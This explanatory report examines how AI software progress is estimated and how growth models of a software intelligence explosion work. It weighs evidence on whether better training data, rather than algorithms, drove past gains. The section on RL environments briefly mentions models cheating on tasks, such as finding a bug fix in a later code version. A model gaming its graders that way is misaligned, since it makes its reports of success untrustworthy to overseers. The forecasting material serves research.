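# Data spending as an input in models of AI software progress, and what data needs that grow with scale would do to an intelligence explosion

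## How software progress is measured and how an intelligence explosion is modelled

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of computer chips grows slowly or not at all, and the gains come from better training methods, data and ways of running AI models. Economists and AI forecasters use simple growth models to judge whether this could happen. They estimate the parameters of these growth models from recent AI progress, which requires deciding how much of that progress came from more computing power and how much from everything else.

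The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the easiest to measure, and most forecasters measure it directly, then group all the progress it doesn't explain into a single quantity. In May 2026 the AI researcher Herbie Bradley proposed treating spending on data as a separate input, and expected that this change would make a modelled intelligence explosion slower.

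### Training compute and the compute that better software saves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whatever the cause. Most of the literature calls this "algorithmic progress", which is misleading because better data also reduces the compute needed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the two terms as synonyms on its topic page *AI software progress*, even though it lists data quality among the causes. Software progress consists of algorithmic gains, which come from better architectures, optimisers and training methods, and data gains, which come from training data that is higher in quality, better chosen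 or newly made.

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to reach the same performance without it. Suppose that one year a developer needs 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model to a certain exam score, and a year later a new recipe reaches the same score with 2 × 10^24. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. Now suppose the developer trains the new recipe on 24 × 10^24 operations, four times as many as the original run. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, so this run has an effective compute of 72 × 10^24. It should perform about as well as the old recipe would have with twelve times its original compute.

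Measures of software progress can mislead when they include distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute and ignore what went into the larger model, so they see a large efficiency gain. That gain is real for anyone who wants a cheap copy of an existing model, but it does not let a frontier developer reach a capability that no existing model has.

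Forecasters express all of these trends as either yearly growth factors or doubling times. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every 12 ÷ log₂(g) months. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Four is two doublings, so Anthropic's spending was doubling every six months, and OpenAI's about every seven and a half months. Halving a doubling time squares the yearly factor.

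### Published rates of software progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate of software progress that several forecasts of an intelligence explosion later used. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score on standard tests of text prediction. They started from a known scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) and the amount of text in its training set. They then multiplied each quantity by a factor that grows with the year of publication, so that a parameter or a word of text counts for more in 2020 than in 2015. The growth in these factors that best fits the scores gives the rate of software progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95%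 interval of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is close to a 3x improvement a year.

That rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a total gain of about 22,000x. The paper is cautious about this figure because nothing in its dataset directly showed a gain of even 10,000x.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale instead of using text prediction. At fixed compute, capability rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises capability by 0.168 units. A year of software progress was therefore worth 1.77 such multiplications, or about a 6x increase in compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6). Separate estimates for three model families ranged from 1x to 50x a year. Among the models with the best software of their time, the central estimate was 9x.

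In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gathered the published estimates and added a personal best guess. The published estimates include one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, both from 2025. The doubling times in the table are converted from the yearly rates, except in the first row.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Doubling time | Stated uncertainty |
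| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | about 8 months | 5 to 14 months (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 7.6 months | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6x | 4.6 months | 1x to 50x across model families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best software | 9x | 3.8 months | 3x to 40x |
| Scher, 2025 | 20x | 2.8 months | 2x to 200x (80%) |
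| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The intervals are wide because the underlying data are poor. An estimate needs each model's training compute, release date and capability, and companies often don't disclose training compute. One common method picks a capability level and tracks which model reaches it with the least training compute, which can leave only a few points to fit a trend to. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an implausible efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

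Statistical models like the one from 2024 avoid such absurd results but depend on assumptions. Anson Ho singles out the assumption that every company has equally good software at any given moment. Parker Whitfill has argued that without it, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated, or substantially faster. With updated data, the interval around the 2024 estimate has widened and now runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

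Another gap in these measurements is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to reason and carry out tasks. There is little public data on how much compute it takes. Anson Ho's estimate of 10x a year is meant to include post-training. Ho says the number might change from day to day, and his 80% range for the doubling time is two months to a year, but it is still Epoch AI's most recent overall estimate.

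All of these rates are remainders, because nobody observes software progress directly. Analysts measure capability and compute, estimate how much of the capability gain is explained by compute, and call the rest software progress. Economists calculate total factor productivity the same way, as the growth in output left after they have counted labour and capital. The problem is that a remainder also includes the effects of anything left unmeasured.

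The 2024 estimate accounts for the amount of training text, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, but not for the text's quality. If a 2022 model learned more from each word than a 2016 model, the cause might have been a better algorithm or better text, and Ho and colleagues say outright that they cannot separate the two with their model. Gains from spending on cleaner text, expert-written solutions or purpose-built training tasks are therefore counted as "algorithmic progress". How much of the measured progress came from such spending is disputed, though Anson Ho now thinks it may be most of the total. The measure also hides the effect of scale, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found by experiment that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

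### The growth model behind forecasts of an explosion

To go from a past rate to a forecast, modellers need a rule that connects research to results. Nearly all of them use a version of one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. With A for software quality and F for research input, the idea production function is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F^λ

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures software quality with an index set to 1 in a starting year. If the next year's models need a third of the compute for the same performance, the index rises to 3. Research input combines researchers' labour with experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which software quality improves.

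Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, F^λ ÷ A^β. More research effort (F) raises this rate, and λ sets by how much. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Better software (A) lowers the growth rate, because the easy ideas are gone, and β sets how quickly. If β is 0.5, the same research effort yields half the growth rate once software has become four times better.

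The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, determines the long-run behaviour. It is usually called the returns to research, and it measures how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* how to get a rough value from history. If software has been growing at a steady rate, then F^λ and A^β must have been rising equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if research input doubles every year while software quality quadruples, software quality doubles twice for each doubling of research input, so r is 2.

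With that shortcut, the estimate of r is only as accurate as the remainder used to calculate it. Erdil and colleagues point out that analysts infer software efficiency from a model, as they do total factor productivity, and that adding another factor to the model leaves less growth to attribute to ideas, which lowers r. If half of the doublings in the example came from bought data, research would have produced only one doubling a year, and r would be 1.

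The threshold is 1 because F rises along with A once AI systems take over the research. Better software then means more or better artificial researchers on the same chips. Before that, research input grows as fast as companies can hire people and buy chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a toy example in which one AI system writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems.

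If the second doubling takes six papers, two systems need three months to write them. If the third takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two systems finish in a month and a half, and if the work keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Including two months for the first doubling, the times add up to eight months, when software quality would in theory become infinite. Real software would reach physical limits first, and r would have to fall as it approached them.

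Ideas get harder to find in both toy cases, but the work needed for each new doubling grows by more than the workforce in the first case and by less in the second. The workforce itself doubles each time. Replacing F with A in the equation makes the growth rate A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and falls if r is below 1. With λ set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. This factor is 1.5 in the first case (r of about 0.63) and 0.75 in the second (r of about 1.7).

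Software can still improve rapidly for a while when r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress slows to a more ordinary pace. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

Modellers know the equation is crude. The step that ties research input to software quality is exact only if A measures how efficiently a model runs, whereas the published rates mostly measure how efficiently developers can train one. If experiments are essential to research, a fixed stock of chips may limit progress however many artificial researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that the standard model lets unlimited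 numbers of researchers work in parallel, although many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. If the tools for dividing up and coordinating research improve too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

The equation has no term for data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* defines software as every source of AI progress other than added compute, including data. But its simulation has only two inputs, cognitive labour and experiment compute. Better data therefore counts towards the output, while the money spent on it is not counted as an input. Ho and Whitfill note the same gap in their own model.

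### Bradley's proposal

In a post on X on 26 May 2026, Bradley suggested that forecasters address that gap with three changes. The first is to split the remainder into real algorithmic gains and gains bought with data. The second is to model data spending the way they already model training compute, with its own growth trend. Bradley put its doubling time at about half that of compute. The third is to allow for scale-dependent data needs, meaning that the amount, quality or kind of data a model requires changes as models get larger or more capable. Bradley expected the first two changes to slow a modelled intelligence explosion significantly, and the third to slow it further.

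Data spend is the money an AI developer pays to obtain data. It covers work by hired experts, licences for existing material, and purchased training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. Research by the developer's own staff into filtering or generating data counts as research input, not data spend.

Half the doubling time means that data spend grows faster than compute. If compute doubles every six months, data spend doubles every three, so compute grows 4x a year and data spend 16x. With training compute growing at 5x a year, the same rule gives 25x for data spend. At 4x and 16x, a company that now spends twenty dollars on compute for every dollar on data would spend equal amounts on the two in a little over two years.

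If fast-growing spending on data bought a good part of past software progress, then research achieved less than the usual calculation implies, and the true r is lower, which would make an intelligence explosion slower. An explosion inside a data centre multiplies artificial researchers, but it doesn't automatically multiply the budget for human experts and licences, or the supply of what that budget buys. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disputes the stronger forms of this worry but accepts that much of the measured progress may well come from better data. It adds that forecasts of an explosion, including Forethought's own, have been too aggressive if better data becomes much harder to get once the explosion begins.

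Bradley's short post gave no derivation for the slowdown and no source for the doubling time, so the size of the effect is still unclear. Spending that grows 16x a year should be visible in what AI companies pay their data suppliers.

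## Telling data gains from algorithmic gains

An AI developer can improve its training data without paying a supplier. Its researchers might find a better way to filter web pages it already holds, or its existing models might generate new practice problems. Suppliers' revenue therefore reflects only some of the gains from data. To identify which, forecasters have to separate data gains from algorithmic gains, and the data a developer buys from the methods it discovers.

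The label "algorithmic progress" blurs both distinctions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists five things that people put under it:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as a better architecture or optimiser
- techniques that let a model handle long inputs without running out of memory
- engineering for particular hardware, which keeps more of each chip's capacity in use
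- better data, including expert work, filtered text and text written by other models
- changes that add abilities rather than save compute, such as image input, tool use or long reasoning before an answer

Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the list quickly, but the list points to a real risk of double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and usage drops to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. Anyone who records that recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, and also counts all the new chips as compute growth, counts part of the same growth twice.

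### A test for the two kinds of gain

In this section, "method" means the architecture, optimiser and training procedure. A data gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls when a developer changes only the data, and an algorithmic gain is the corresponding factor when the developer changes only the method. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) proposes training models with 2022 and 2025 methods on data from each period, using the same compute, to see where the improvement comes from.

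The test works well when the two gains are independent. The table gives made-up amounts of compute needed to reach some exam score.

| | Old data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | 12 | 6 |
| New method A | 4 | 2 |
| New method B | 12 | 2 |

Method A needs a third of the compute that the old method needs on either dataset, so the total gain of 6x splits into 3x from the method and 2x from the data. Method B also gives a total gain of 6x with the new data, but it gives no gain on the old data. If the developer changes the data first, the data gain is 2x and the algorithmic gain is 3x. If the developer changes the method first, the algorithmic gain is 1x and the data gain is 6x. Both splits are correct, because part of the gain comes only from using the new method and the new data together.

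Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the technique behind today's reasoning models, resembles method B. Millidge counts it as one of the few big algorithmic advances of recent years, but calls it "vitally dependent upon the datasets". The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and makes the successful approach more likely. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The algorithm therefore needs tasks of the right difficulty and a model already trained well enough to succeed sometimes.

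The two gains seem to interact much less in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported an experiment that paired each of seven methods with each of seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. The sum of one effect for the method and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as interaction. But the models were small, and the experiment did not cover reinforcement learning.

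The size of a gain also depends on the capability analysts pick. Anson Ho pointed out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that estimates for image recognition can differ tenfold depending on the performance level chosen. A new dataset can help on one test and hurt on another.

### Buying data and researching it

In a 2026 interview with Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people should be careful about what they mean by "data". A company can pay experts to write or label individual examples, or it can pay researchers to find better ways of choosing and making examples. His example is the step from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to FineWeb, a much larger collection from 2024. Researchers built FineWeb without paying experts to write its text. They trained small models on differently filtered versions of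 the web and kept the filters that helped. Greenblatt would rather call this an algorithmic improvement, since anyone can study it with some chips and no expert data. By the test above it is a data gain, because the data changed and the method could stay the same.

For forecasts of an intelligence explosion, Greenblatt's distinction between research on data and purchases of data matters more than what the gains are called. Research on data uses labour and experiment compute, which the standard growth model already includes as research inputs, so it should speed up if AI systems take over research. Purchases from human experts would not necessarily speed up. Removing every data gain before estimating r would therefore overcorrect, because the model misattributes only the gains from purchased data.

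AI agents can already do some of this research. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that choose which documents to train on. After each attempt, the system took about ten minutes to train small models on the chosen text, then gave the agent the score. In an overnight search of 200 steps, the agents found selection rules that beat several human-designed ones. The gains were small, though. The starting collection was already well filtered, and the largest model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, predicted text about as well when trained on a random sample of that collection as when trained on the agents' selection. On a set of 22 benchmark tasks, the agents' best rule scored 27.3 and the random sample 26.1.

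### Six borderline cases

| Case | What the developer bought | What researchers discovered | Reusable at no further cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier that filters web text | Chip time; the web crawl is free | How to recognise useful pages | Yes |
| Synthetic text written by a model | Chip time | Which instructions and mixtures work | Yes, both the text and the instructions |
| Distillation from a larger model | Chip time, or access to someone else's model | How to learn from another model's outputs | Partly; each new student needs its own training |
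| An RL environment built by contractors | Simulated software, tasks and graders | Which tasks to order and how to grade them | Yes, until the model masters the tasks |
| A method that needs the right dataset | The dataset, unless made in-house | The method | The method, yes; new skills may need new data |
| A changed ratio of data to parameters | Nothing, if the developer has enough text | The better ratio | Yes |

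*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a cheap way to filter web pages for educational value. Researchers had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings. They ran the classifier on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and kept the pages that scored 3 or higher, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens. Running the classifier took 6,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $18,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour. A model trained on the filtered text scored 33.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 38 billion tokens. A model of the same size needed about 300 billion tokens from the next best open collection to match that score, so the filtered text saved almost 90% of the compute. The researchers released the data and code, so other developers can get the same gain for free. But models trained on the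 collection without this filter were better at predicting posts from sites such as Reddit and 4chan.

Synthetic data costs more because a model has to write it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained a new model on each version, mixed half and half with ordinary web text. The model trained on pages rewritten as maths problems averaged 15.3 across benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best collection of ordinary web text and 13.1 for pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. Using a 27-billion-parameter model to rewrite the pages gave no better results than using a 1-billion-parameter one. Most of the value was in the prompt, which is a few sentences long and free to copy.

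The mixture of data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, with large amounts of data, training on a blend of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. But figures like these can leave out the compute used to generate the text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generating the synthetic text took 27% of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. If generating the text takes 20% of total compute, an apparent gain of 5x is really 4x.

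Researchers improved the ratio of data to parameters by correcting their method, though the result can look like a data gain because the model trains on more text. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes about as much compute as one with 32 billion parameters and 630 billion tokens. Developers favoured designs closer to the first until 2022, when Chinchilla showed that about 20 tokens per parameter, as in the second, works better. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it made little difference until models became very large, and because finding it took many expensive training runs. Any developer can now use the better ratio, but one with only 200 billion tokens would have to find more text, or repeat what it has, to benefit fully.

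### What an RL environment is and how people build one

An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe it as the actions a model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as files or a copy of a website. Each task in the environment has an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another language model. In a copy of Excel, for example, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales records, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table. One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

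Builders first make the simulated software, then write tasks and graders for it. Next they look for ways a model could cheat. A model asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the same code, so the builders have to hide it. They also test difficulty. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at first, because a task the model always fails may be impossible. A person can check this by trying to solve the task without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task for harder ones. So although an environment can be reused in many training runs, it loses value as models improve.

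Interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise, and one worry is that contractors will get a language model to do the work.

Language models can build environments well enough for some tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which separate AI agents build a coding environment, write the tests and write the problem statement. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments covering activities such as shopping and travel. The four methods compared in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) each used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments for command-line work. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens,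 that is less than 30 cents per environment. The price comparison with contractors is rough, because these environments are much simpler than a faithful copy of Slack and the methods start from existing tasks.

Greenblatt thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use a lot of AI labour to build it. Patel doubts that expert judgement matters so little, and finds it hard to see how anyone could have made the models of 2022 good at coding without human experts. Both could be partly right, since a developer buys tasks from a contractor, but its own researchers have learned which tasks to ask for.

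### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation mostly produces data gains, because the small model (the "student") can keep much the same method while the larger one (the "teacher") gives it a better training signal. With the teacher's compute included, the full cost is:

total compute = training the student + running the teacher + training the teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) uses a version of this formula to compare distillation with ordinary training. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student for the same compute, up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives the better result. Distillation saves compute when the developer also uses the teacher for other students or as a product.

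DistilBERT, an early distilled model, shows how much the accounting matters. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that it kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student, the gain is about 33x. Counting the teacher as well, the total is 103% of the original compute, so there is no gain at all. If ten students of that size shared one teacher, each would account for 13% of the teacher's training compute, a gain of nearly 8x. (These sums leave out the cost of running the teacher.)

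Leaving out the teacher's compute can also make compute growth look like software progress. If nobody improved any method for three years, but the largest models used more training compute each year and developers distilled each one into a student of fixed size, the students would still get better because their teachers did. An analyst who counted only the students' compute would find that the same capability took less compute every year. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of given quality has been falling about 3x a year. It probably can't explain all the measured progress in training, since Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

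Synthetic data raises the same problem when a stronger model than the one being trained generates it. With the best technique in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a 300-million-parameter model learned as much from its text as it normally would from 1.8 times as much text. The technique relied on synthetic text from an 8-billion-parameter model that another company had already trained.

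### Quantity, quality and coverage

Even among data gains, some are much easier to get from research than others. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, credits Bradley with dividing the data a developer might lack into three types:

- **Quantity** means more data like the data a developer already has, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** means data that shows the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions to hard maths problems.
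- **Coverage** means data on knowledge or skills that are missing altogether. A developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel, for example, but no record of how an expert builds one step by step.

Filtering can raise the average quality of data, and using a model to rewrite web pages can raise both quantity and quality. Neither improves coverage much if a skill is missing from the source text. The developer then has to record people at work, pay experts to demonstrate the skill, or build an environment where a model can discover it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Research on existing text is therefore least able to replace data purchases when the developer needs to fill gaps in coverage.

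### Why spending is a poor measure of data gains

"More data" can mean more training tokens, a larger stock of data held by a developer, higher annual spending on data, or a larger gain in capability from the data. These can move in different directions. FineWeb's educational filter cut the usable stock from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and lowered the number of tokens needed to reach a given exam score, yet capability rose, with almost no spending on data. In reinforcement learning, the number of training tokens can grow while the stock stays the same, because a model may attempt one task 64 or 128 times.

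Spending also differs from the stock of data because the stock builds up over time. If data spending grew 16x a year, as in the example based on Bradley's proposal, 94% of all the money ever spent on data would have been spent in the past twelve months, and the total would grow as fast as yearly spending. If spending then levelled off, the stock would keep growing, though more slowly, and old tasks would lose value as models mastered them.

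Higher prices can make spending rise faster than the data it buys. A developer that moves from $200 tasks to $2,000 tasks spends ten times as much for the same number of tasks, and may or may not get ten times the benefit. Exclusive contracts cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain. Exclusivity keeps a task away from competitors but doesn't make it better for training.

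Data can also improve without any increase in data spending. Barber and Denain heard that AI companies were building more environments themselves, which moves the cost from data spending to salaries and compute. The cost of producing synthetic text moves in the same way. Most of the collections in Patel's pretraining experiment were different selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, so the gains from better text there had little to do with buying data.

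Even a perfect record of spending on data would not show how much capability the data added. Greenblatt guesses that leading developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and takes this as evidence that data purchases are not the main driver of progress. Patel replies that oil is about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

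## How much of past software progress came from data

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much data has contributed to AI progress. Some fit statistical models to the published results of existing AI systems, but this has mostly failed to separate the contribution of data from that of methods. Others train new models and change the data and the method one at a time, which has produced a usable estimate, though only for small models and freely available text.

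### Splits estimated from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) made an early attempt for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They extended a dataset of 124 models, each with a score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and assumed that accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Effective compute grows when developers use more operations or when better algorithms get more out of each operation, and effective data grows in the same two ways with images.

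The paper used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among algorithms, compute and images. Credit can depend on which change an analyst counts first, so the Shapley value averages over all six possible orders. By this measure, better algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the improvement between well-known models. Better use of compute explained 4 to 11 times as much as better use of images.

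For images, algorithms expanded effective data by an estimated 38% a year, but the 95% interval ran from −47% to 134%, so they might not have helped at all. The dataset was too small to determine the data terms without extra assumptions about their likely size. When Erdil and Besiroglu dropped those assumptions and refitted the model to resampled data, about 5% of the fits gave unrealistic values.

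Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models and got the opposite result. They credited 81% of the improvement between a simple 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models and more text, 17% to better use of data and 2% to better use of parameters, so better use of data made up nearly nine tenths of the software improvement. But that category includes gains from both better algorithms and better text.

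The split was also unstable. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The estimate of the overall rate of progress changed much less. Ho now calls the split "pretty weak evidence" that data mattered most.

Even the overall rate may be wrong, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after they have seen how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives the example of a company whose methods are so good that it can lead the market with a modest dataset, so it has little reason to collect more. A weaker rival uses far more data and ends up with a similar model. A statistician who can't see the difference in methods would conclude that extra data hardly helps, and would then attribute too much of the yearly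 improvement in models to software progress.

The 2024 estimate shows signs of this. In controlled experiments, doubling the training text cuts the part of a model's error that comes from limited data by about 23%. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the same doubling cuts it by less than 3%. They calculated the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by the effect of scale, so if they understated that effect about ninefold, they overstated the rate about ninefold. Correcting for this would change a halving time of eight months to six years.

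Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. The usual estimation method could also underestimate the rate if the companies with the most data also have the best data engineers. In Whitfill's simulation, where the true rate was 45% a year, the method gave 93% when companies with better methods tended to use less data and 16.5% when they tended to use more.

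The differences between companies do seem to be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how the size of the smallest model able to reach a given exam score has fallen over time. Industry-wide progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to this decline. A company's advantage could be a private dataset or a private training method, and we can't tell which from published results.

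### Millidge's argument from experience

Beren Millidge had a different reason for thinking that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge's August 2025 essay, which proposed testing old and new methods on old and new data, predicted that the data would matter much more than the methods. Millidge said this prediction was based on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

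The main example compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs much better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which contains large amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions. But Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute, so part of its lead comes from extra compute rather than software progress.

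Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Developers have moved from training on random web pages to training on material that closely resembles the tasks people use to judge models. Llama 2 may still know more than newer models about obscure forum posts from 2008, which people don't test for. If this is right, data's share of software progress is high for exams and coding, and could be much lower for skills that developers don't target.

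Ho finds the argument fairly convincing, partly because it is hard to believe that architecture alone explains the gains. Progress of 10x a year would add up to a gain of around a million times over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' architectures are not very different. Ho still isn't sure that better data explains all of the rest. Some of it may come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

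### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Patel's 2026 pretraining experiment was a version of the test Millidge had suggested. The seven methods were openly published training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection of web pages. Patel's team trained each model with between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens.

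They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because a test of how well each model predicted text would have favored models trained on similar text. For each recipe and text collection, they plotted score against compute, then worked out how much less compute a newer version needed to match an older one. At the largest compute budget, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

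Progress was uneven. The Pile, a collection that includes research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of its extra material helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The ranking might have been different on a test of legal or scientific knowledge.

When the team changed both the recipe and the text, they found a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If the two separate gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44x (12.0 × 3.7). The two gains must therefore partly overlap, and data's share depends on how the overlap is divided between them.

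Efficiency gains multiply, so it is natural to compare them by counting doublings. Better text alone gave 3.6 doublings, better recipes alone gave 1.9, and the two together gave 3.9.

| How the gain is credited | Data | Recipe | Total | Data's share of the doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate gains, multiplied | 12.0x | 3.7x | 44x | 66% |
| Joint gain, data first | 12.0x | 1.2x | 15x | 92% |
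| Joint gain, recipe first | 4.0x | 3.7x | 15x | 52% |
| Joint gain, average of the two orders | 7.0x | 2.1x | 15x | 72% |

The last row is a Shapley value, as in the image-recognition study. Its 72% is probably the best single figure, because it uses the gain the team measured and doesn't favour either order. It is still imprecise, because the error range for the joint gain runs from about 11x to 20x. At the bottom of that range, the new text alone would account for the whole gain.

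The compute savings from recipe and text overlap, even though their effects on test scores were nearly independent, because scores rise faster with each doubling of compute at smaller budgets, so each added point saves a smaller multiple of compute there. Suppose that an old recipe with old text scores 20, 30 and 34 points at budgets of 1, 10 and 100, and that new text and a new recipe each add 4 points at every budget. With either one, a model reaches 34 points on a budget of 10 instead of 100, which is a gain of 10x. With both, it needs only the budget at which the old combination would have scored 26. If scores rise evenly with each doubling of compute between 20 and 30 points, that budget is about 4, so the total gain is 25x rather than the 100x expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

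A real interaction between the effects may also have played a part. The team's check of whether the effects added up was noisy because it used only one budget and one training run per combination. Gains also fell short when combined in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where a set of improvements to the method would have given 21.7x if their separate gains had multiplied, but together gave 7.9x.

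### Whether the split holds for larger models

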